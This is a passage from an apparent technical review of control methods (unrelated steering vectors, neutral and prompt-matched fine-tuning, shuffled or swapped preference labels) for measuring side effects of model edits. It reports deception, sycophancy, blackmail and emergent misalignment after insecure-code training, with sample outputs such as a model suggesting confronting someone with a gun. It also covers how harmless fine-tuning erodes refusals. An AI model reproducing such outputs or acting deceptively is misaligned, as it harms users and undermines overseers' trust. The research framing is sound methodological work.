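The unedited model provides a neutral baseline. An unrelated vector shows how far the behaviour moves when researchers push the model along some other meaningful direction. If it moves just as far as it does with the target vector, the shift alone doesn't show an effect specific to the target concept. Smith concludes from the GLM-5 results that AI companies should rely less on unrelated vectors as baselines because they are not neutral, but this misunderstands the purpose of the control.

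A particular unrelated vector may be a poor control for two reasons. "Top" and "bottom" have associations with good and bad, or with status, that could plausibly affect a model's conduct. A vector from one pair of sentences may also owe its effect to accidents of wording. Both possibilities are easy to test with more sentence pairs and other contrasts, such as a book on the left or right of a desk. If the effect disappears, it was specific to the original two sentences. If many unrelated contrasts change the blackmail rate, the behaviour is fragile, and a large change under the intended vector is weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

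The intended vector may have the same problems. Anthropic's prompt-pair vectors also came from single pairs of short texts, and the words "fictional" and "real" have other associations. Researchers are less likely to look for such flaws when a vector does what they expected. A control that gives a surprising result is therefore useful even if it turns out to be flawed, because the intended vector may well have the same flaw.

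The starting rate of the behaviour may explain why unrelated vectors had large effects in GLM-5 while random features had little effect in Claude. In the replication on Qwen, the two signs of the random vector gave leaking rates with odds of 15.7 and 0.92. These differ by a factor of 17, so each sign changed the odds by a factor of about √17, or 4.1, from their geometric midpoint. The same change would raise the rate of a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time to only 0.4%, and a test with 100 prompts would then find no cases about two times in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0 out of 100, so the test could have missed effects of this size from its random controls. An earlier version of the model, which already misbehaved occasionally, also reacted more strongly to steering against evaluation awareness. Still, none of the ten random features came near the 8–9% rate produced by Anthropic's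 strongest vectors.

An unrelated vector that changes the target trait can help test the original claim. If evaluation awareness restrains misbehaviour, any vector that lowers awareness should increase misbehaviour, and any vector that raises awareness should reduce it, whatever the vector was meant to represent. Anthropic found a noisy trend of this kind in its audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where settings with fewer mentions of a test had more concerning behaviour. General damage could produce the same trend by making the model less observant and less careful, but it is a poor explanation for a vector that makes the model mention tests more and misbehave less, as the top-shelf vector did in GLM-5.

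## Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data

For edits made by fine-tuning, the closest counterpart to a random steering vector is *neutral fine-tuning*. Researchers train a second copy of the original model on harmless data unrelated to the target trait, using the same training settings as the edit. If the neutral copy shows the same side effect, training on the trait isn't needed to explain it.

Researchers use this control to subtract the effects of further training in general. A chat model's refusals, tone, answer length and coherence depend heavily on the last stages of its training, and new examples on almost any topic can shift them. A model trained on brief factual answers, for instance, will start to write briefly. Suppose fine-tuning a model for warmth raises its agreement with false claims from 20% to 34%, and fine-tuning a copy of the original model on astronomy questions raises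 it to 25%. Researchers would then attribute 9 points of the increase to warmth, since the other 5 would probably have followed from any similar training.

### Matching the training settings

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested for it with a matched control. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased ordinary sentences with and without an added love of something such as dolphins. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each set of paraphrases, using 10,000 examples per copy, ten passes through the data, and the same learning rate and batch size. The paraphrasing, filtering and training affected both copies equally, so any difference between them comes from the added preference or from chance.

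For most edits, the following need to match:

- **Starting model.** Both runs start from the original model. Training the edited model on harmless data tests how durable the edit is, which is a different question.
- **Examples, tokens and steps.** The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. Equal steps can still hide unequal amounts of text. If the edit's answers average 200 tokens and the neutral ones 50, the control has a quarter as much to learn from.
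- **Learning rate and optimizer.** These determine how far each step moves the weights.
- **Trained weights.** Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose *rank* limits how complex the change can be.
- **Chat format.** Both runs need the same template, the same system prompt and the same rule for which tokens count towards the loss.
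- **Answer length and refusals.** If only the edit's data include refusals, the control may lose the habit of refusing for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Researchers can't easily correct for a mismatch in training settings afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one study in which harmful answers became slightly less common between one and five passes through the data, and another in which they generally became more common with more passes. Few studies had varied the learning rate or optimizer.

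### Equal steps, unequal change

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a chat model's refusals. In the newest follow-up, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Three of their datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contain narrow tasks (GSM8K maths problems and MedQA medical exam questions). Every run had 200 steps and a batch size of eight. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that four of the models complied with, as a range over datasets and repeated runs.

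| Model | Before training | Task data, LoRA | Instruction data, LoRA | Instruction data, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.3–1.4 | 34.0–59.0 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 1.4–3.8 | 23.3–33.7 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 21.9–28.1 | 46.2–91.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 0.3–1.0 | 13.2–21.9 | not tested |

Using maths problems as neutral data for Llama would suggest that further training has almost no effect on refusals, whereas using Alpaca would suggest a very large effect. But task data aren't always safe. GSM8K, a set of maths problems, raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that GSM8K, a sentiment dataset and code all made Llama 2 and Mistral easier to attack.

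Cao and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They trained simple classifiers on the original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers worked as well as before. At the last token before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and to 87% in the others. A classifier for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation at that token, falling to 58% in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Harmless training thus reduced both kinds of separation just before the answer, but where refusals had weakened, the separation by harmfulness shrank more than the separation by length. It is still unknown whether this extra loss causes the weaker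 refusals.

The same number of training steps can have unequal effects, partly because the model gives some answers lower probability than others. For each training token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the gradient on the token's logit is p − 1. The gradient's size is 0.05 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.95, and 0.90 if it gave 0.10. Common optimizers rescale gradients, which weakens the relationship between probability and update size, but gradients in inconsistent directions still tend to cancel over many steps.

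Researchers could instead train the control until its loss equals the edit's. But the average loss on a dataset has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the answers + KL(answers ‖ model)

The loss is the entropy of the answers plus a KL term. The entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are even to a perfect predictor, so only the KL term measures what the model has yet to learn. Suppose warm conversations have an entropy of 1.2 per token and maths solutions 0.3. A model fine-tuned on the conversations to a loss of 1.3 has learned them almost perfectly, but a maths control might start below 1.3 and need no training to match it. Matching the fall in loss is a little better, but the fall still depends on how much the model had to learn from each dataset.

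A third option is to match the models on how far each has moved from the original. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which measure of distance best predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations explained 52–55%, and changes in weights explained 34–58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

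Later results are less encouraging about using KL to predict forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in those losses. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each comparison had only six runs. KL is still a better choice than distance between weights, but two models with equal KL may have forgotten different amounts.

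Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, but an edit and its neutral control have different tasks, so researchers need a shared set of prompts. The choice of prompts raises the same objections as it does for steering vectors. A practical compromise is to train both with the same settings, save checkpoints of the control throughout training, and report its side effects and KL at each one. Readers can then compare the two runs at equal steps or at equal KL. The early checkpoints matter most. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

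### GPT-4o after a few steps of human-written data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found an even faster effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They mainly studied models that become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad data, such as incorrect car-repair advice. In the appendices, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people. The harmless sets included correct maths solutions, general questions and answers, programming problems, and functions from public code, with 3,516 to 6,000 examples each. Some of the code came without prompts, so GPT-4o wrote them. A grader model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 44 questions for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

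After only 5 to 10 training steps with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2, models began to give mildly incoherent and sometimes misaligned answers. For one model trained on ordinary Python functions, 2% of answers were misaligned and 8% were incoherent. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning. The grader marked 28% of its answers to that question as misaligned.

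The misalignment that follows fine-tuning on harmless data is probably different in kind from the misalignment that bad advice produces. It rose and fell with incoherence, and it stayed below 1% for every dataset once Wang and colleagues excluded models with more than 5% incoherent answers, or 15% under a looser definition of incoherence. Human-written data with naturally occurring errors had only slightly and inconsistently worse effects than harmless data. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was strongly active in the models trained on bad advice, but not very active in the models trained on harmless data. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the datasets, often almost imperceptibly, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. The researchers suspect that both problems come from training a model on text unlike its own.

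Harmless data can also amplify an existing fault. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% on the misalignment test before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data raised the score to as much as three times that level while the answers stayed coherent, and most of the bad answers were of the same few kinds as before. In a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. Harmless data may therefore raise or lower the same measure, depending on the starting model.

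### Drift in values and preferences

Neutral data can also shift a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models, which had no earlier chat training, on one of two popular datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

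Suppose an edit for compassion raises a model's support for immigration by 0.20, and fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raises it by 0.15. With Alpaca as the control, only 0.05 of the increase is attributable to compassion. Most definitions would count Alpaca as neutral, since it isn't meant to teach political opinions. Chat models that already have settled answers may shift less.

Some drift has no consistent direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities of preferences for particular animals while models trained on data meant to carry no preference. Some rose, others fell, and some rose sharply before returning to their earlier level. Preferences with higher starting probabilities fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. As with steering, the same push moves a fairly common behaviour further than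 a rare one, so a neutral control matters most for behaviours the model already shows fairly often. Because the drift is irregular, researchers should compare the edit with the control at the same training step, not only with the control's final state.

### Six controls in the Alignment Forecasting benchmark

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built neutral controls on a larger scale. Their benchmark tests how well AI systems predict whether a dataset will make a model misbehave, so they needed to know how much a model changes when trained on data that should be harmless. The control datasets cover astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. For each subject, GPT-5.4 drafted about 1,200 questions with answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and the researchers kept the first 1,000 that passed.

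For each model, the researchers used the same training settings on every dataset, harmless or not. Open-weight models made three passes through the data with a batch size of 32, or about 94 steps. To avoid favouring any particular result, the researchers chose these settings by the model's loss on a general instruction dataset. They then tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind and 20 answers per question.

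With so many answers, even a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore also require a shift to exceed a floor set by the harmless runs:

floor = mean + K × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's shifts in that kind of misbehaviour across the six controls. K was chosen for each model by repeatedly setting the floor with three controls and testing it on the other three. The chosen value was the smallest K that wrongly flagged at most 5% of the held-out results on average.

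For example, suppose the six controls change a model's sycophancy by −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so with K = 2 the floor is 3.8 points. A warmth fine-tune that raises sycophancy by 3 points would not count as harmful, but one that raises it by 14 would. The attributable effect of the larger shift would be 14 − 1 = 13 points, subtracting the control mean, because the floor is used only to judge whether a shift is unusual.

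Some models barely changed on the harmless data, so their floors were near zero. The researchers estimate that the full rule would wrongly flag only 0.76% of new harmless results. When they dropped the health control and recalculated the floors, 8 of 426 test results changed, all from "no effect" to "effect". In those cases, the health run had been unusual enough to raise the floor by itself. A study with only one neutral dataset could easily pick an unrepresentative one.

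These controls used tidy, model-written answers, which were much milder than OpenAI's human-written data. The tests were also multiple-choice, whereas GPT-4o's strange behaviour appeared in free text. GPT-4o drafted the benchmark's harmful answers and GPT-5.4 the harmless ones, so some of the difference between the harmful and harmless runs could come from the style of the model that wrote the data.

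### Choosing the neutral data

Training on a model's own answers should change it least. If the model samples an answer y with probability p(y), the average training push is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual samples push the weights in various directions, but on average they cancel. This holds exactly only at the first step and for unfiltered samples. Choosing the best answers adds a direction, and repeated passes let the model memorise particular ones. In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, models still stayed closer to the original when they trained on their own correct answers, sampled afresh during training, than when they trained on answers from outside.

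*The Balloon Effect* (2026) trains its edited models on 200 statements of a favourite animal mixed with 400 of the original model's own answers to unrelated prompts. The control is a neutral version that replaces the 200 statements with more of the original model's answers, so both runs have 600 examples and 75 steps.

The neutral data should generally come from the same author as the edit's data, even if other data would change the model less. Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o and four other models on warm replies that GPT-4o had written. If the controls for the other four were trained on each model's own answers, the attributable effect would include the side effects of learning to write like GPT-4o. If they were trained on human-written answers, they might become incoherent in ways the warm models never did, and the comparison would subtract that incoherence. The best neutral data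 for that edit would be GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions, in an ordinary tone and at a similar length.

The same reasoning applies to style. If the edit is trained on long conversations, training the control on bare code functions or one-line answers would change the format of the model's answers in a way the edit doesn't. Matching the edit's style reduces such irrelevant differences, provided the style doesn't include the trait. This can be hard to ensure for warmth, because friendly phrases are common in ordinary chat data.

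Data written by another model may also carry that model's preferences. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models to favour one demographic group's answers to survey questions and then used them as teachers. Smaller models picked up the preference from the teachers' task data, which contained no opinion questions. So reading the neutral data for unwanted content is not enough. If the same model wrote both the neutral and the value datasets, its general preferences should affect both runs. Subtracting one run's results from the other's then removes much of their influence.

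### When the control itself drifts

A control that causes a lot of drift makes the edit's side effects look smaller than they are. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B complies with 1% of harmful requests before training and 20% after a warmth fine-tune. If a control model fine-tuned on maths data complies with 1%, the effect attributed to warmth is 19 points. If one fine-tuned on instruction data complies with 40%, the effect is −20 points, and warmth seems to reduce harmful compliance. Both controls use harmless data and identical settings, so researchers can't choose between them on those grounds.

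Researchers should subtract the control's drift if the edit's training would have caused it even without the trait. If training on GPT-4o's ordinary answers, with the same length and share of refusals, raises compliance to 8%, researchers can attribute only 12 points to warmth. But if the drift comes from a feature of only the neutral data, such as rambling text or a lack of refusals, subtracting it corrects for something that never affected the edited model. Comparing the control with the unedited model is the simplest way to notice this problem. If incoherent answers account for the drift, researchers should apply the same coherence limit to both runs.

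Whether to subtract the control model's compliance rate also depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release the warm model needs to know that it complies with 20% of harmful requests, whatever the cause. Subtracting the control's rate helps answer the narrower question of whether a different trait, taught in the same way, would have done less damage.

Even then, subtraction can mislead when either warmth or training alone would be enough to weaken refusals. If refusals are so fragile that any training on new answers breaks them, the warm and neutral models may both reach 20%, leaving an attributable effect of zero. This shows only that warmth added nothing to the damage from training, and warmth might still weaken refusals when researchers induce it without fine-tuning.

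Neutral data also differ from the edit's data in topic. A model trained on astronomy sees no conversations with distressed users, so a difference between it and the warm model may come from the emotional conversations rather than the warmth of the replies. Adding more neutral datasets won't resolve this ambiguity unless they cover the same topics. Controls that share the edit's prompts can resolve it, but they can drift too, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found with one model trained on secure code.

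## Fine-tuning on the same prompts with different answers

*Prompt-matched fine-tuning* removes the difference in topic between the edit's data and the control's. Researchers keep the edit's prompts, replace the answers with ones that lack the trait, and train another copy of the original model with the same settings. Both copies are trained on the same subjects, users and formats, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the effects of these and leaves the difference due to the answers.

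### One training item in three versions

In an invented training item for a warmth edit, a user says that their sourdough has collapsed again and that they feel useless, and asks how hot the oven should be. The prompt stays the same while the answer changes:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| With warmth | "I'm so sorry, that's disheartening after all your work. Bake it at about 230 °C, and the next loaf will be wonderful!" |
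| Without warmth | "Sourdough usually bakes well at about 230 °C." |
| With the opposite of warmth | "About 230 °C. Any recipe would have told you that." |

All three answers give the same temperature, but the warm one also promises that the loaf will turn out well, which nobody can know. Training a model on thousands of such answers would teach it unfounded reassurance as well as warmth, and a comparison with the neutral version couldn't separate their effects. Researchers can check for this before training by scoring both sets of answers for length, accuracy and agreement with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 of their warm rewrites with the originals.

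The opposite-value version is easy to misread as a neutral control. Let U be the rate of the side effect in the unedited model, D the change from training on these prompts at all, and k the change from the value. If the opposite value has an equal and opposite effect, the three trained models have these rates:

- with the value: U + D + k
- without the value: U + D
- with the opposite value: U + D − k

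If a value raises a rate by k and its opposite lowers it by k, subtracting the neutral model's rate gives k, but subtracting the opposite model's rate gives 2k. Suppose the warm model agrees with 34% of false claims, the neutral one with 24% and the cold one with 14%. The effect attributed to warmth is 10 points against the neutral model and 20 against the cold one. Halving the larger figure gives the correct effect only if the two values have symmetrical effects. If coldness had no effect on agreement, the cold model would also be at 24%, and halving the gap would give 5 points instead of 10.

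The cold models in the warmth study are the best-known control of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for cold rewrites that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which made them closer to plain answers than to hostile ones. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original error rates, while Llama-70B improved slightly. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of them.

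These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning on those conversations doesn't cause the errors by itself. They are less useful for measuring how many errors warmth causes, because part of the gap for Llama-70B comes from the cold model's improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and directness alone might help a model contradict a user. For GPT-4o, the learning-rate multiplier also differed. It was 0.25 for the warm model but 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was unstable at higher rates. The lower rate may be one reason the cold GPT-4o stayed close to the original.

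Training on neutral replies to the same prompts would settle some of this. The researchers already had the original replies, but GPT-4o wrote the warm ones, so training on the originals would change the author as well as the tone. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the originals without changing their tone would give a closer match.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

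The experiment had two controls, each of which changed either the requests or the answers in the training examples. The "secure" set paired ordinary coding requests with secure code. The "educational" set kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on both control sets, with seven random seeds each, and again found almost no broad misalignment (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The table combines the original GPT-4o result for insecure code with the later GPT-4.1 results for the controls.

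| Training set | Request | Code in the answer | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure | 20% on eight questions, 6% on 48 others |
| Secure | Ordinary coding task | Secure | Near zero |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Insecure | Near zero |

The secure control makes it unlikely that training on code, or fine-tuning in general, caused the misalignment. The educational control shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, because a model trained on the same flawed programs did not become broadly misaligned. The remaining explanation is that the training data paired innocent requests with harmful answers, which implies an assistant that deceives or harms its users.

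The misalignment rate for the insecure model depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance. With a control near zero, the attributable effect is about 20 points on the eight questions and 6 on the 48, and even a good control can't correct for selecting questions by their results.

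The secure set is also less well matched than its description suggests. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as secure answers to the same prompts, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that it shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure set. Some of the difference between the two models could therefore come from the tasks. The educational set helps here because it has the same answers as the insecure set, so the underlying tasks are presumably much the same.

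A control model could also look harmless because it failed to learn from its data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) rules this out for the educational control, whose models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure set.

However, when Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure version stayed near zero. GPT-4o trained on the educational set did so only 0.3% of the time. The educational framing in the training data therefore seems to have confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

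Ordinary prompts can also miss the effects of an edit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they used a system prompt to tell the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. Researchers should therefore test both the edit and the control on ordinary prompts and on prompts that resemble the training data.

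In their work on warmth and resistance to harmful requests, Cheung and Yang also rewrote the user messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming answers. This can show whether warm answers have to weaken safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the user messages, because a calming answer to a rude user differs from a warm answer to a friendly one.

### Random seeds and training time

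Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models separately on insecure code and secure code, with two random seeds, and had another model score their sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They define emergent misalignment as the difference in alignment between the insecure and secure models, because training on secure code also made some models slightly less aligned.

One prompt was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship". The version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

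Only two of the 12 models had a significant difference with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code scored 3.06 points lower than its secure counterpart with one seed and 4.42 points lower with the other. The differences for Qwen3-235B were 1.02 and 1.21 points. Three more models had a significant difference with only one seed. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, had a nonsignificant difference of 0.99 points with the first seed and a significant difference of 2.06 with the second. A study that trained one edited model and one control could have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference, depending on the seed.

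The difference also appeared late in training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 was about as aligned as its secure counterpart until step 8 of 40, when it had already learned 93% of the insecure coding skill. A comparison at step 8 would have found almost no side effect, even though the edit was nearly at its intended strength.

### Forty-nine datasets with different kinds of control

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark by researchers at ETH Zürich, gathers 49 fine-tuning datasets from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. Earlier studies found that 41 of them cause misalignment, and 30 of those 41 have both aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The main experiments fine-tune each of eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, which gives 104 edited models, and there are as many controls. Every one of the 13 datasets except insecure code has a control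 with closely matched prompts.

The researchers tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 prompts. They left out test prompts from the same subject area as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not count as a side effect. They also left out sycophancy for models trained to be sycophantic. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

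Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The table gives average shifts, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| Behaviour | Edited models | Control models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Anti-human attitudes | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
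| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

The control models barely changed on most behaviours, so nearly all of the edited models' shift can be attributed to the misaligned answers. The controls also make loss of ability an unlikely explanation. The edited models scored 1.36 points lower on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following, while the controls scored 0.14 points higher, and ability was only weakly related to the shifts in misbehaviour.

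Deception is different because the control answers made the models more honest. The unedited models deceived in about 54% of cases on average. From there, a shift of 0.429 is a rise of about 20 points, and a shift of −0.114 is a fall of about 5. Subtracting the control therefore adds the benefit of good answers to the harm of bad ones, so the control acts partly as an opposite-value control.

The scale can exaggerate such a fall. Increases cannot exceed 1, but a model that deceives 70% of the time at first and then stops completely scores (0 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about −2.3. Studies that use this measure should also report the raw rates, as this one does.

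Three of the main datasets train undesirable traits directly: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Training for sycophancy shifted the other behaviours by 0.33 on average. Every prompt-matched control had an overall shift of at most 0.090, so at least 0.24 of the 0.33 can be attributed to the sycophantic answers. This is one of the clearest results in this literature for a personality edit, although the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

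The one unusual control was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, with an overall shift of 0.275. Ministral's other controls all stayed at or below 0.090, so the secure-code set or this particular run seems to have caused the shift, rather than a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Since the secure and insecure sets have mostly different prompts, comparing them can't show how much of Ministral's shift on insecure code comes from the flaws in that code.

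A small difference from the control can also mean that the edit barely worked. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.001 across all the datasets. The researchers suggest that their training method reached only part of the model's unusual architecture. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether bad answers would affect this model under full fine-tuning.

### Shuffled preference labels

For preference training, researchers can build a control by keeping the same prompts and pairs of answers but randomly shuffling the labels that mark the better answer in each pair. This removes the link between the labels and the value. If a model trained on the shuffled labels still shows the side effect, learning the value isn't needed to explain it.

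Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains on the labels directly, without a separate reward model. At the first step, random labels make the gradients from different pairs mostly cancel, just as the contributions to a sign-randomized steering vector do before researchers rescale it. For 10,000 pairs whose real labels all favour the value equally strongly, the total gradient in the value's direction is typically 1/√10,000, or 1%, as large with shuffled labels as with the real ones.

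A shuffled control therefore lacks the value and is also a weaker intervention. Training it for longer isn't an easy fix, because the model may start to memorise individual labels. Researchers should report how far both models moved from the original.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows how a shuffled control can change a conclusion. The study gave extra weight in training to answers that people had preferred, then measured how well the models predicted human-written answers. For each of four combinations of model and dataset, it built ten controls by randomly reassigning the weights among answers to the same prompt. All 40 controls predicted human answers worse than a model trained with equal weights, and the real preferences did no more damage than any of them. But the real preferences changed the target behaviour more than every control, so only the intended effect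 was specific to human preferences. One possible reason for the side effect is that unequal weights make training depend on fewer answers, whichever answers get the extra weight.

Li, Teng and colleagues used shuffled labels in a study of moral values, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026). They trained four models on 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions in two ways. One was DPO on answers that agreed or disagreed with the judgements. The other, representational similarity optimisation (ReSO), changed the activations so that actions people judge alike have similar representations. The side effect was the change, in percentage points, in how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded on the HarmBench test.

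| Model | DPO | ReSO | ReSO with shuffled labels | ReSO minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11.41 | −11.45 | −2.34 | −9.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.41 | −9.15 | −4.36 | −4.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.33 | −5.33 | −1.67 | −3.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.67 | −2.00 | −1.33 | −0.67 |

The shuffled control reproduced 20% of ReSO's benefit in Qwen3-8B, but about two-thirds in gpt-oss-20b, where few attacks succeeded to begin with. These shares may be too high because Li and colleagues chose the checkpoint from each run whose activations best matched human judgements on separate data, which favours checkpoints where a shuffled model happens to resemble the real one. When they instead tracked Qwen3-8B throughout training, the shuffled control produced no detectable change in attack success.

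DPO made every model easier to attack, but the study has no shuffled DPO control, so we can't tell whether the moral preferences caused the harm or whether any DPO training on short moral judgements would have had the same effect. ReSO used the same judgements without causing this harm, so the judgements alone don't explain it.

A shuffle can also change how much the model has to learn. If training imitates the preferred answers and the original model already tends to give them, shuffling would replace many of them with answers the model was unlikely to give. The control model would then have more to learn than the edited model.

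Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, compared shuffles of different strictness, but they tested coding ability rather than a value. They asked a model trained on code to choose between two ordinary words on thousands of unrelated prompts, then trained a second model on 5,664 of its choices. The second model solved 51.22% of a set of programming problems. A control trained on shuffled choices solved 46.19%. A stricter shuffle, which also preserved the number of disagreements with the original model at each level of difficulty, gave 45.88%. A control trained on the original model's own choices solved 46.65%. The attributable effect was therefore between 4.57 and 5.34 points, depending on the control. This range is much narrower than the uncertainty intervals, which ran from about 1 to 9 points. The agreement between controls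 makes the result more convincing.

### Reversed preferences and style-only pairs

Researchers can also swap every label, so that the model learns to prefer the answers the edit would reject. Swapped labels remain consistent, unlike shuffled ones, and the first training update is as large as the edit's but in the opposite direction. This control has the same weakness as other opposite-value controls.

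*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used swapped labels to study how preference data pass on a liking for a particular animal. Models trained on the normal labels beat a control in 60% to 98% of comparisons. With swapped labels and DPO, the win rate was 2% for cats, 4% for lions and 28% for pandas. If swapping only removed the preference, the win rates should be near 50%, unless many comparisons were ties. The lower rates suggest that the models learned to avoid the animals from the swapped labels. Comparing normal and swapped models would then overstate the effect of the normal labels.

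If the kinder answer is usually longer, preference training may teach length along with kindness. Style-only pairs control for this by using two equally kind answers, with the preferred one longer by the same average amount as in the real pairs. A side effect that appears both in the model trained on these pairs and in the model trained on the real pairs may come from length. The method also works for headings or lists, but not for features that are part of the value, such as friendly wording when the value is warmth.

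None of the studies above used style-only pairs, and few of the value and personality studies among them used any preference-label control. Li and colleagues come closest, but they shuffled the labels only for ReSO.

### When a neutral answer teaches evasion

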